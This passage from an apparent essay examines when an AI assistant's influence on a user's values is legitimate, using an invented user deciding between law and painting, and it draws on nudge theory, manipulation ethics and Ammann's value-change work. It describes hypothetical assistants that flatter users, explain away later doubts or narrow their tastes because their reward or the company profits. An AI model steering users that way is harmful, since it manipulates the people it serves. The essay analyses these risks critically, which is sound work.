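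Some newer work no longer looks for a neutral objective. *Constructive Alignment* aims for practical ways to govern influence responsibly, with no theoretical guarantee of neutrality. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalisation can also assume fixed preferences, because a personalised assistant aims at its current estimate of what the user wants. It cites a proposal by Kanwal and Tran to treat alignment as regulating how AI systems affect the way people's preferences develop. That seems more realistic than trying to remove all influence, but whoever does the regulating will need a way to tell good influence from bad.

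### Serving Ana's considered judgement

Of the eight objectives, privileged reward comes closest to the idea that an assistant should help people act on the desires they would endorse after some thought. The developer picks one cognitive state, θ*, and scores every step as the person would in that state. For Ana, θ* might be Watson's cool moment. Because a tired or flattered Ana wouldn't be doing the scoring, the assistant would gain nothing by flattering her late at night or wearing down her doubts.

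Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this objective if the developer picks a state that leads to good behaviour. They list similar ideas, including work by Evans and colleagues on correcting for temptation and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster". But the formal model can't identify that state, so the developer needs an account of what makes a change in someone's values legitimate to justify trusting one state over another.

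Even with such an account, the chosen state may be one that Ana never reaches. Philosophers who define good judgement by an ideal observer usually require that observer to be fully informed, impartial and calm. No developer can put Ana in that condition and ask her what she thinks, so the developer would have to infer her ideal judgement from her ordinary choices and remarks, which requires assumptions about which of them reflect bias. If the developer assumes that tired people's wishes don't count, the ideal Ana will stay at the firm, but she may leave if the developer assumes that people raised to value security tend to undervalue art. Either way, the developer's assumptions would partly determine the judgement that the assistant serves.

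Serving θ* can also move the real Ana away from it. Suppose that, after a month's rest, she calmly decides that making partner is worth any amount of work. An assistant trained to serve that judgement would encourage her to take every case and talk her out of every holiday. Within a year, she might be exhausted and want to stop, but her new view wouldn't affect the score. This is the poet's problem again, and choosing a more reflective state doesn't remove it, because people can reflectively endorse a life they would later regret.

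Ana might also have more than one considered judgement. A month's rest at her sister's house and a month in a painting studio could both leave her calm, well informed and honest with herself, but with different views about her career. To let Ana decide, the developer could define θ* as whatever state she reaches after thinking it over with the assistant. But the assistant could affect which state she reaches, so it would again have an incentive to steer her towards the one whose judgement is easiest to satisfy.

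One possible improvement is to ask Ana how she would want to change her mind, as well as what she thinks of the outcome. She may not know whether she wants to paint for a living, but she may be fairly sure that she would be happy to be swayed by a fact about unpaid leave and unhappy to be swayed by a compliment. Carroll and colleagues' model can't represent such preferences directly, because its reward functions score what the system does and not how the person changes. They suggest that reward functions that also score the move from one cognitive state to another might capture autonomy better. An assistant could then lose points for flattery even if Ana was delighted with the result. The developer would still have to decide when to ask for her standards, since they are part of her cognitive state and a conversation could change them too.

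## Does the user's later approval justify the influence?

A developer who can't define Ana's considered judgement in advance could ask her afterwards whether the assistant's reply left her better off. Governments have a similar problem when they try to influence citizens' choices without forcing them, and one well-known proposal is to rely on whether those citizens would later approve. Later approval is a good test for many everyday choices, but it is much weaker when the influence has changed how people judge the result, as the assistant's reply to Ana might do.

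### Better off, as judged by themselves

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out the proposal in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge steers people towards one option without removing the others or making them much harder to choose. Examples include reminders, warnings and enrolling employees in a pension they are free to leave. Choice architecture is their term for how someone arranges and presents the options. Some arrangement is unavoidable. A cafeteria must put some food at the front of the counter, and in their example customers take more of whatever is there.

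By one standard, nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". This lets a designer help people without deciding how they ought to live. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) compares such help to a satnav, which picks the route after the driver picks the destination. The satnav is paternalistic about means, because its route is supposed to be better than the one the driver would choose, but not about ends. The same standard would suit a company whose assistant advises millions of people, since the company would not have to decide whether art matters more than a salary.

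Pettigrew (2023) explains in *Nudging for changing selves* that the test is hypothetical and depends on what someone would say after the nudge if they had plenty of time, all the relevant evidence and no irrational habits of thought. Pettigrew adds that they should be glad of the nudge as well as the choice it led to, because some people would rather choose badly on their own than well under someone else's influence. Ana could be glad that she stayed at the firm and still resent the assistant for calling her wish a symptom.

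### When the nudge creates the preference

Sunstein sorts cases by what the person wanted before the nudge. The examples for Ana are invented.

| Before the nudge | Sunstein's example | A similar case for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| A clear preference | Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so his doctor texts him | She has decided to resign and asks for a reminder of her notice period |
| A self-control problem | Ted wants to stop smoking, and graphic images on the packets get him to quit | She wants to go to her painting classes but stays on the sofa, so the assistant suggests going with a friend |
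| No firm preference, or one that the nudge changes | Thomas can't decide whether to have an operation, so he follows his doctor's advice | She can't decide whether her wish to paint is a symptom, so she accepts the assistant's answer |

The test works well for Luke, who wanted his medicine before the texts came and still wants it. It also works for Ted, who wished he could quit long before he saw the images. Such cases may be common. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had some problem with self-control. But someone like Ana can admit to such a problem without knowing which of her desires causes it.

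Economists call a preference like Thomas's endogenous because the nudge helps produce it. His doctor recommends the operation, stressing how much he could lose without it, and Thomas goes ahead and thinks he is better off. If the doctor had advised against it, stressing how much he could lose by having it, Thomas would have refused and been just as satisfied. The test only rules out advice that Thomas would be unhappy with afterwards, and Sunstein accepts that the doctor can't use it to decide what to advise.

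Ana is in the same position, because she would probably be grateful for either reply once she had accepted it. A reply that led her into a job she hated would fail the test, but both of these pass. A company could therefore pick whichever reply made it more money and truthfully report that its users were grateful. Carroll and colleagues' final reward, which scores everything by the person's view at the end, has the same weakness.

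Some decisions, such as having a child, change people far more than a conversation does. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls these transformative experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, a person who has one learns what it is like, which they could not learn any other way, and it also changes things such as their core preferences and goals. Painting full time might be one for Ana, because she may not be able to tell from painting on Sundays what it would be like, and a few years of it could change what she cares about. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) argues that the test gives no single answer for such decisions, since people might be happy with either choice.

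They suggest that comparing people's welfare directly might settle the matter, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared. But measuring welfare can run into the same problem. The economist Douglas Bernheim notes that people who have had a colostomy report being about as happy as everyone else, yet are often willing to pay large sums to reverse it. He thinks they have probably changed what they count as normal when they rate their happiness. Similarly, Ana might rate her life seven out of ten both as a lawyer and as a painter, but mean different things by seven.

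Sunstein also suggests looking at what well-informed people choose when nobody has set a default. Their choices would at least be evidence from outside the conversation, though they would show what other people value.

### Is there a preference underneath?

The test would have a single answer if Ana already had a true preference that exhaustion and the assistant's wording only hid from her. Thaler and Sunstein's book encourages this idea by describing bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) argues that the book switches between two interpretations of the test and would have been less persuasive if it had kept to either one.

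Many behavioural economists share this picture of hidden preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) say in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that it treats each person as a perfectly consistent reasoner trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. These economists try to correct the faults and recover what the inner reasoner wants. Infante and colleagues object that psychology gives little reason to believe such a reasoner exists.

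One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money gave the mug a median value of $3.12. Students who had already received the mug, and could sell it back, gave it a median value of $7.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, so the difference looks irrational. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, which an economist would have to know to remove the error.

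Removing every error might not help either. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is nearer the front of the counter. They give him perfect reasoning, memory and self-control, and all the information ever published. He now knows exactly how each food would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but these facts may not determine how much pleasure is worth how much health. If they don't, he makes no mistake by still taking whichever is nearer the front. This is one way Ana could have more than one considered judgement, even when rested and fully informed.

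Infante and colleagues respond to the objection that the inner reasoner is the slow, reflective thinking that corrects people's quick reactions. They argue that this slow thinking probably evolved later, to support the quick kind, so there is no obvious reason why it should produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself.

They do accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as picking a more expensive tariff when energy companies sell an identical supply at different prices. Everyone agrees that paying less for the same supply is better, but people don't agree on which of Ana's two careers is better.

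### Narrower tests for mistakes

In defence of behavioural economics, Sunstein replies that people's errors are often too obvious and too harmful to wait for a definition, as Sugden paraphrases him in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*. That is reasonable for Ted's smoking, but it doesn't help when the error isn't obvious. *The Econ within or the Econ above* also defends correcting preferences, without assuming an inner reasoner. It relies instead on structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together. But Ana could probably make her attitudes fit together as either a lawyer or a painter.

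Bernheim's reply is more useful here, because he also doubts that people have true preferences already formed inside them. He thinks they often weigh up the different parts of their lives only when they have to choose or answer a question. He therefore separates direct judgements, about things people want for their own sake, from indirect ones, about how to get them. In his example, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She picks a yellow box of pears over a red box of apples because she misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas. Her mistake is in her indirect judgement about the boxes, and her direct judgement about fruit is fine.

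Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstands the options or their consequences, and would choose differently if they understood. American tourists in Britain make this kind of mistake when they step into the road after looking only to the left. He doesn't rely on regret to identify mistakes, because that would arbitrarily favour the person's later view over their earlier one. The same objection applies to relying on a user's later gratitude to justify an assistant's influence.

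After excluding mistaken choices, Bernheim allows the remaining ones to conflict. If someone values an object at anything from $3 to $5, depending on how the question is asked, he concludes that it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to them. He calls one option unambiguously better than a second only if the person never chooses the second when both are available.

This would let an assistant correct some of Ana's errors. Resigning is a mistake if she doesn't know about her firm's unpaid leave and would take it if she did. Deciding to stay is also a mistake if her decision depends on a false claim about what caused her wish. But if she knows the facts and sides with whichever desire the assistant has just discussed, Bernheim's method can't rank the two desires. That seems reasonable, but it gives the assistant no guidance about which desire to discuss.

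Sugden doubts that facts and values can be separated so clearly. He discusses an experiment that Bernheim helped run, in which people valued the same investment under two descriptions, one giving its final payout and the other its rate of return. When people misunderstood compound interest, the researchers treated as correct the value they gave after seeing the payout. Sugden objects that both descriptions are equally accurate, and that people without financial training may not reason by first working out the facts and then consulting their tastes.

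Bernheim has the stronger argument about this example, since someone who can't work out what an investment will pay is missing something they would want to know. But Sugden also argues, more importantly for Ana, that people's sense of what matters in life may depend on momentary cues as much as their choice of snack does. If so, her answer would still depend on what she happened to be thinking about, even if all her facts were corrected.

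Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes a passage in which Sugden says that Sunstein is wrong to think that nudges change people's preferences. In Sugden's version of Thomas's case, the doctor directs Thomas's attention to the benefits of the operation. On that view, Thomas's later approval might show only what he was attending to when someone asked him.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

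A designer could also ask people beforehand, and accept a nudge only if they would approve of it both before and after. Pettigrew shows why this is not enough. Suppose someone mildly prefers to stay childless but would love being a parent after adopting. If the government nudged them into adopting, they would be glad of it later, but their earlier preference would rightly seem to count against the nudge. Now suppose someone else wants to adopt and would still prefer parenthood afterwards, but would by then value both parenthood and childlessness far less. They would approve of the nudge at both times, even though they would have been better off childless.

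Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves. Each self scores the life in which it exists, and the person weights each self and averages the scores. A nudge is legitimate if these averages favour it both before and after it happens. In his examples, the present self gets three-quarters of the weight and the future self gets one-quarter.

| Person | Choice | Score before | Score afterwards | Weighted average |
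|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would love being a parent | Adopt | 8 | 128 | 38 |
| Would love being a parent | Stay childless | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Would be unhappy as a parent | Adopt | 128 | 12 | 99 |
| Would be unhappy as a parent | Stay childless | 120 | 120 | 120 |

This blocks the nudge into unhappy parenthood but allows the other nudge, which Pettigrew first describes as seeming illegitimate. The happy parent's 128 is so large that the present self would need about 97% of the weight to override it. Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories succeeded under real-time reward for much the same reason. Like adding up Bob's scores, the method also requires different versions of a person to use the same scale.

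The weights can decide the result in less extreme cases. Suppose Ana now leans slightly towards law, and her past and future selves score the two careers as follows.

| | Staying in law | Painting |
|---|---|---|
| Ana before law school | 4 | 10 |
| Ana now | 10 | 7 |
| Ana later, living that life | 9 | 14 |
| Average if Ana now gets 80% of the weight and the others 10% each | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| Average if Ana now gets 60% of the weight and the others 20% each | 8.6 | 9.0 |

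Pettigrew gives some guidance on choosing the weights. People should normally give every self some weight, unless they find that self's values morally abhorrent. They may owe more weight to a past self who made sacrifices for them, as Ana might to the student who gave up painting for law school. They are also allowed to give less weight to a future self in whom they don't recognise themselves. These rules allow a wide range of weights, and both sets in the table seem to fall within it.

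A designer would also have to find out what weights a person uses. Pettigrew suggests listening to what people say about their future selves, watching their choices, and looking at what similar people do. Many people have never set any weights, and for them he would allow a nudge only if there is strong evidence of how they would have set them. He doesn't think using statistics for this is disrespectful, since we can predict that someone will choose an hour of pleasure over an hour of pain without denying that they choose freely. But people agree much less about whether to leave a legal career than they do about pain, so statistics would be a less reliable guide to that choice.

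An assistant can change Ana's weights as well as estimate them. If it says, "You'd hardly recognise yourself as a struggling painter," she may give her future self less weight. If it asks her to picture a morning in her own studio, she may give that self more. Moving from one set of weights in the table to the other reverses the result, even though the scores stay the same.

### Arranging options and changing standards

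In most of Sunstein's straightforward cases, the nudge doesn't change the standard by which the person judges the result. He describes a professor, Edna, who has long thought it would be a terrific idea to join her university's pension plan but has never done so. When the university starts enrolling staff automatically, she is very glad. Her approval is good evidence because it rests on a view she already held.

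The burnout reply leaves Ana's options as they were but changes what she thinks her wish is worth. She then uses that new view to judge the reply, so her approval is much weaker evidence than Edna's, even if she is just as sincere and has thought about it for longer.

The difference is one of degree, because nudges can change people's standards too. Sunstein's Jonathan likes talking on his phone while he drives, until vivid warnings lead him to stop. Afterwards, he can't imagine why anyone would do it. Gretchen enjoys high-calorie lunches until her employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria, and she comes to like salad a lot. Sunstein admits that such success may not be entirely comforting, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has learned to love Big Brother. Conversation can also leave a person's standards unchanged, as when an assistant tells Ana about unpaid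 leave.

Pettigrew points out that nobody forms their standards entirely alone, since family, friends and the media all contribute. He worries about a government creating its citizens' goals because of the government's power, and the same worry applies to any other actor with great power over someone's life. Ana's sister has little such power, but a company whose assistant advises millions of people on their careers may have much more.

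Changing someone's standard isn't always wrong, either. Most people would say the warnings did Jonathan good, but their reason would be that using a phone while driving is dangerous, which was true before he agreed. No comparable fact settles Ana's question. If the assistant was right to change her view of painting, something other than her gratitude must justify it, such as how the assistant changed her mind.

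## What separates help from manipulation?

If Ana's gratitude can't justify a reply that changed her standards, the justification may have to come from how the change happened. Suppose her firm hires a hypnotist to make her want to stay. By the end of the session she wants to stay, wants that desire to override her wish to paint, and has no doubts about either. On Frankfurt's account, the desire to stay is now her own because she identifies with it wholeheartedly, but most people would say the firm put it there. The manipulation objection is that a manipulator could in principle implant both a desire and whatever attitude makes it someone's own. Watson's account faces the same objection, since the hypnotist could also give Ana a new idea of a good life.

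Frankfurt accepted the consequence. He argued that circumstances nobody chooses shape everyone's character, and that someone who gets a new character from a manipulator is still responsible for acting on it. He has a point, because a person who disowned every value whose origin she didn't control would have none left. But his answer is about Ana's responsibility for what she does next. She could really want to stay, and be responsible for staying, even though the firm had no right to make her want to.

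The hypnotist is also an extreme case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates "global manipulation", which rewrites all or most of a person's mind, from ordinary tactics such as charm and guilt trips, and notes that few philosophers have explored how the two relate. An assistant's reply is an ordinary influence, since Ana keeps nearly all her other values and can use them to examine what she has read. So the objection shows that endorsement isn't enough, but we still need a test of the process to tell whether a particular reply helped or manipulated her.

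### Looking back at how the desire arose

The philosopher John Christman proposed a historical test in the 1990s. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she would not reject it after learning how she came to have it. She needn't have thought about its origin at the time, but when she looks back, nothing must be interfering with her ability to reflect. So if the hypnotist also made Ana approve of hypnosis, her approval wouldn't count.

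Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, give a reason to consider how a person came to have their attitudes. They call accounts like Frankfurt's "static" because these consider a person's attitudes only at the moment of decision. One of their examples is a hiring manager who uses AI to cut 250 applicants to five or six. If the software is biased, she may act against her own commitment to fairness, and a static account can explain what went wrong. But if years of using the software had left her caring less about fairness, her decisions would match her values again, and nothing would be wrong on a static account.

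Suppose Ana accepts the burnout reply and later looks back. She might find nothing to reject if she describes what happened as "An assistant noticed that I was exhausted and said so." But she might well reject it if she says, "A company trained software on people's ratings, people gave good ratings to explanations that calmed them down, and the software called my wish a symptom." Both descriptions could be true. The painting reply can also be described in two ways, as reminding her of a lasting wish or as telling her what undecided people enjoy hearing. The result of the test therefore depends partly on who describes the history to her, and that person could influence her much as the assistant did.

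Ana would probably learn more from reading the reply she didn't get. If she saw that either reply would have convinced her, she could ask herself how much to trust the view she now holds. She wouldn't need to know anyone's motives, so this would work equally well for an assistant that steers people without anyone intending it to.

A harder problem is that Ana's judgment of how she changed, like her gratitude, may rest on values that the reply changed. Christman's conditions exclude a review distorted by hypnosis, but they can't exclude every review affected by the original influence, or nobody's approval of what they learned from a good teacher would count. Ana's later approval of the process is more reliable than her later approval of the outcome because it at least makes her consider how she changed, but it still isn't fully independent of that change.

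### Influence she can't see

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence". By their definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the target doesn't notice the influence and couldn't easily have noticed it.

Ana can see every word of the burnout reply. She might overlook its suggestion that a wish caused by burnout doesn't count, though she could find it by reading carefully. She has almost no way to discover that the assistant says something similar to most tired people who want to change careers. So whether the influence is hidden depends on whether "the influence" means the reply's words, its unstated assumption or the pattern across users. The same is true of the painting reply. The pattern matters most for unintended steering, because each reply may look reasonable by itself.

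But defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out familiar cases. The encyclopedia points out that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet people call them manipulation. If the assistant told Ana every evening that her children would suffer because of her hobby, she would know what it was doing. The definition may also include too much. The philosopher Ron Aboodi describes an instructor whose tone of voice, gestures and pictures help students pay attention without engaging their deliberation. Students may not notice this influence, but Aboodi considers it harmless.

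One way to save the idea is to require only that the manipulator's intention be hidden, as the philosopher Radim Belohrad does. That seems right for people, since someone nagging Ana may be open about the pressure but not about the reason for it. But if nobody intended the assistant to steer her, there is no intention to hide, and neither reply counts as manipulation on this account. Buijsman and colleagues mention Michael Klenk's rival view, which emphasises the manipulator's carelessness. This fits assistants better, because a developer who rewarded an assistant for satisfying users, without checking how its replies affected their judgement of their own desires, could be careless without intending to steer anyone.

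The developer might answer that an assistant has to mention something first, so some influence on Ana is unavoidable. Defenders of nudges make a similar argument, and the encyclopedia offers a counterexample. Jones is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview and can't help bumping into people. He notices a rival for the same job and bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Similarly, an assistant can't avoid choosing which of Ana's remarks to take up, but that wouldn't excuse a company for favouring the burnout reply because it had learned that the reply kept people subscribed.

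Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery or as pressure. The encyclopedia's list of common tactics includes exaggerating an option's advantages, making someone doubt her own judgement so that she relies on advice, and creating a mood in which an option seems more appropriate than it is. If the assistant states the burnout reply too confidently, it comes close to the second tactic, because it gives Ana a reason to distrust what she feels. The painting reply may create such a mood, since it is exhilarating to be told who you really are. But to show that the mood misled her, someone would have to know how appropriate leaving the law is for her. Similarly, according to the encyclopedia, making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if the act really is seriously wrong. Tests for trickery can therefore identify false or exaggerated claims in either reply, but if both replies are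 accurate and differ only in emphasis, the tests can't show which one was the trick.

### Being able to change course

Nora Ammann's essay series *The Value Change Problem* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann takes "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. A change in someone's values is legitimate if it comes about in an acceptable way, whether or not the new values are good.

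Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love the music. Finley has no opinion of jazz, but a recommender system keeps suggesting videos about it, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Ammann calls the first change largely legitimate and the second largely illegitimate, and thinks the third has features of both. The cases differ in how much each person directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

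Ana has some of Daniel's control, since she raised the subject and can close the app. But she can direct the conversation without controlling how it changes her. Her ability to correct the change depends heavily on how the assistant tells her to treat later evidence. If the assistant says that exhaustion may be causing her wish and that she could rest for a month to see whether it persists, she can discover that the explanation was wrong. If it says instead, "Whenever the wish comes back, remember that it's the exhaustion talking", she will treat the wish's return as further proof of the explanation, when it could have been evidence against it. The assistant can do the same in the painting reply by telling her that any hesitation is only fear.

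This gives a reason to object to some versions of both replies without deciding which career suits Ana, so Ammann's test seems more useful here than the definitions of manipulation. It also gives some protection to a wish she can't yet defend. The philosopher Agnes Callard would call Daniel's suspicion that jazz was worth the effort a proleptic reason, a partial grasp of something good that a person doesn't yet fully appreciate. Ana may have a similar reason to try painting seriously, and an assistant that demanded a complete justification first would stop her from finding out whether painting is worth the effort.

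The test also doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, Ammann has the same worry about assistants that Krueger and colleagues had about news services. An assistant could, without malice, get better at predicting someone's requests by narrowing their tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries. The essay borrows a measure called performative power, a firm's ability to change the behaviour of the people its software serves. A firm with little of it can only forecast from past data, whereas a firm with a lot can in effect choose how people will behave and then predict that.

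In a reply beneath the essay, one of the researchers behind the penalty for changing users' preferences argued that systems don't always gain by making people predictable, because clickbait can win a click today and leave the user's interests more erratic. The researcher also distinguished accidental side effects from changes that a system's objective rewards, and pointed out that even a wholly benevolent firm would struggle to specify which changes are legitimate. Ammann agreed that the pressure towards predictability comes from prediction combined with commercial incentives. The distinction between accidental and rewarded changes matters more to a developer, who would fix the two problems differently, than to Ana, who finds both kinds of change equally hard to correct.

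Ammann doesn't regard self-determination as a complete account of legitimacy, and it has awkward results. Pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful would fail the test. Ammann accepts that the test will sometimes exclude good changes, but thinks giving it up would risk much worse ones. Many ordinary choices are also hard to reverse. Ana can't easily get her job back after resigning, and nobody can undo becoming a parent. Rejecting advice because it recommends a permanent step would be too strict. A more plausible requirement is that Ana can keep questioning the advice before she takes the step, and the value behind it afterwards.

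### Changes an assistant might prevent

The other risk Ammann describes is that AI could, even without persuasion, stop people from changing in ways they have every right to. For example, Ana's assistant might store the note "values financial security" and use it to choose what to tell her about. It might then suggest savings accounts and never mention the residency for older artists in the next town. Those suggestions would fit the note well, but Ana would never see the evidence that might have changed her mind.

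Schiller and colleagues imagine systems that choose a person's restaurant meal, their date, and their outfit for the date. Each choice might please the person, but predictions of what they already like would increasingly shape what they experience. In Ammann's example, George asks an assistant what hobby to take up. If the assistant optimises for the values he already has, he is less likely to come across something he would have learned to love.

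The explanation draws on C. Thi Nguyen's work on "value collapse". Values direct people's attention, and an explicit version of a value directs it more narrowly. Once a school measures learning by grades, students and teachers pay less attention to what grades don't capture, such as curiosity or wisdom, and so become less likely to notice that anything is missing. People normally correct imperfect ideas of what matters by running into things those ideas don't cover, and they can't do so this way if a system removes those encounters.

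Ammann argues that a society which systematically kept people from pursuing new values would be authoritarian, because it would take away their freedom to shape their own lives. Ammann also cites John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable and should leave themselves room to find out. An assistant that once fails to suggest a residency to Ana does far less than such a society, and may not harm her at all. But the argument becomes stronger as people rely on assistants in more parts of their lives, because they then have fewer other chances to discover what the assistants leave out.

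### Does a shift need a manipulator to be wrong?

Under both Ammann's account and the historical test, something can go wrong with a person's values even when nobody has manipulated her. Buijsman and colleagues defend such a claim, and a published dispute followed.

One paper warns that people who repeatedly use AI to support decisions, such as doctors and managers, could have their values shifted without noticing. It acknowledges that philosophers disagree about what makes such a shift authentic, but proposes that, at a minimum, the person must be able to become aware of it. Otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her "practical identity", meaning the central commitments that structure how she sees the world and acts. The paper also argues that a shift in values is harder to detect and repair than a lost skill, because the person would have to decide which of two competing sets of values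 was really hers.

Part of Buijsman and colleagues' evidence is an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI. These people made errors that matched the AI's bias, and kept making more errors than other participants after the AI was gone. Buijsman and colleagues also cite Jakesch's experiment, in which people wrote about social media with a biased AI assistant. Only 10% of participants detected the assistant's bias when it agreed with their existing opinion, and only 30% did when it disagreed.

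These results support the claim that AI can influence people without their noticing, but they are weaker evidence about its influence on values. A habit of misreading images isn't a value, the experiment tested people only once without the AI, and an opinion about social media is seldom central to anyone's identity. Buijsman and colleagues only "postulate" that inauthentic values build up gradually. The minimum condition is easy to meet if "able" means able in principle, because the participants in both experiments could have learned of the bias if someone had told them. The condition would protect Ana only if it required that she have a realistic chance of noticing the influence.

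Aboodi replied in an article whose title calls this "a WEIRD concern", using the acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026), in *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, report two objections. The first is that inauthentic shifts may matter when manipulation causes them, but aren't a separate problem. The second is that the concern with authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to WEIRD cultures. They respond that becoming alienated from one's own identity is a problem in its own right, which designers should take into account. They add that it is especially pressing outside WEIRD societies, because language models tend to reflect American values.

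How much the first objection affects Ana depends on what counts as manipulation. If carelessness is enough, Aboodi could condemn an assistant that steers her because its developer never checked, and the two sides would disagree mainly about what to call it. If manipulation requires intent, they disagree about her case itself. She might drift over two years, without anyone planning it, towards a view of art that she would have rejected had she watched it form, and it is hard to believe that she would then have no complaint.

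Aboodi could also explain the complaint with the argument, made in a separate paper on education, that people should keep thinking critically about an AI's advice even if its record is perfect, since the AI might still mislead them when the stakes are high. This argument relies on outcomes rather than on autonomy or authenticity. It works well for a doctor, whose patient either has the disease or doesn't, but it helps Ana less, because nobody can say which outcome would show that the assistant had misled her about painting.

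An earlier paper by Aboodi and Shlomo Cohen comes closer to Ana's situation. They argue that manipulation shows disrespect for a person's "deliberative project", her continuing effort to manage her conduct by committing herself to ideals, policies and plans. On their view, whether making someone less rational is disrespectful depends on how much being rational matters to her project. Writing about teaching, Aboodi adds that manipulation can also hinder a project from developing, even when the teacher deceives nobody and means well. A teacher may let students find a popular but mistaken argument persuasive before explaining what is wrong with it, but it is worse to shame them out of questioning a view. Ana is still working out how to live, so a reply that made her ashamed of raising the question would obstruct her in the same way, whichever desire it favoured.

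### Values that nobody forms alone

The second objection is harder to assess. Even in Europe, the idea that people should set their own moral law is fairly recent. According to Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, most European moral thinkers before Kant asked whom people must obey and why, and they usually answered God, nature or a rational cosmic order. Someone who thinks her parents should have a say in her career may find it odd to ask whether her values are authentically her own.

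But she could still object to the assistant. Suppose a model that favours individual ambition gradually persuades her that her parents' wishes are an obstacle. She and her parents could both complain that it displaced values they shared, without claiming that values should come from within. So the objection weakens the case for authenticity as a universal ideal, but there is still reason to worry about how models affect people with other ideals.

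Relational accounts of autonomy, which feminist philosophers in particular have developed, take this seriously without giving up on autonomy. They start from the fact that people learn to reflect, speak for themselves and trust their own judgement from parents, friends and teachers. Other people can also damage these abilities, for instance by treating someone as incapable of knowing her own mind. On this view, an assistant's influence on Ana is not objectionable in itself, since all her values came partly from other people. The relationship should be judged by whether it leaves her more or less able to work out what she thinks and defend it in an argument. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* likewise finds it implausible that machine recommendations inherently undermine autonomy, and limits its concern to steering that is opaque and highly personalised.

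On a relational account, the burnout reply might support Ana if it led her to rest and to talk to colleagues who had felt the same. It would harm her if it taught her to mistrust her feelings and rely on the assistant to judge each one. The painting reply might give her the confidence to show her work to people, or persuade her that the friends who doubt her have never understood her. An assistant could have any of these effects without intending to. Relational accounts identify a kind of damage, but they don't specify exactly how much dependence is too much, and a person can flourish in relationships that look lopsided from outside.

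### What she would approve of with full information

The remaining approach appeals to an ideal version of Ana. An influence would be legitimate if she would approve of it after learning all the relevant facts and thinking for as long as she liked. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

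The condition about agreement matters because Ana may have more than one considered judgement, in which case the method gives an assistant no reason to prefer either reply.

Joe Carlsmith argued in "On the limits of idealized values" (2021) that this difficulty is general. There are many ways to idealise a person. Someone has to decide which facts she learns and in what order, whom she talks to, how long she reflects and how far she may alter her own mind. Different choices could produce different values, and there may be no fact about the person that makes one procedure the correct one. She could ask her ideal self which procedure to use, but she would first need a procedure for choosing that self. Carlsmith concludes that people can't rely only on discovering their values this way, and at some point have to choose.

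A defender could reply that only the reasonable idealisations of Ana need to agree, and for many influences they would. Hardly any informed version of her would approve of the hypnotist or of a lie about burnout. Her ideal selves might also agree about methods while disagreeing about careers. The contented lawyer and the contented painter could both be glad they learned about the unpaid leave, and both could say they would have resented being told that every later doubt was a symptom. Idealised endorsement is therefore more useful for judging how an assistant influenced Ana than for deciding which desire it should have favoured. But somebody still has to guess what these imaginary people would say, and an assistant or developer with an interest in the answer could easily guess wrong.

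### Applying the tests to a transcript

Researchers who study real conversations usually have only the text. The table sets out how much of each test they could apply to it.

| Test | What the text can show | What else a researcher would need |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | Which considerations the assistant raised, and when | Ana's view of that history, ideally after reading the other reply |
| Hidden influence | Unstated assumptions | What Ana noticed, and how the assistant answers other people |
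| Trickery and pressure | False or exaggerated claims, shaming, nagging | A standard for how strongly she ought to feel |
| Intent or carelessness | Very little | The developer's records of what it rewarded and checked |
| Ability to change course | Whether the reply invites later evidence or explains it away | What she could and did reconsider in the following months |
| Inauthentic shift | What she says she values that day | Her values before and since, and whether she knew of any change |
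| Relational | Whether the assistant belittles her judgement or turns her against other people | Whom else she can talk to, and how much she relies on the assistant |
| Ideal endorsement | Important facts that the assistant left out | A judgement by someone who doesn't exist |

Reading the text works best for detecting pressure, false claims and replies that explain away later evidence, because a reader can point to the sentence responsible. Slow shifts and unintended steering are the hardest to detect this way, because every sentence may be acceptable on its own.

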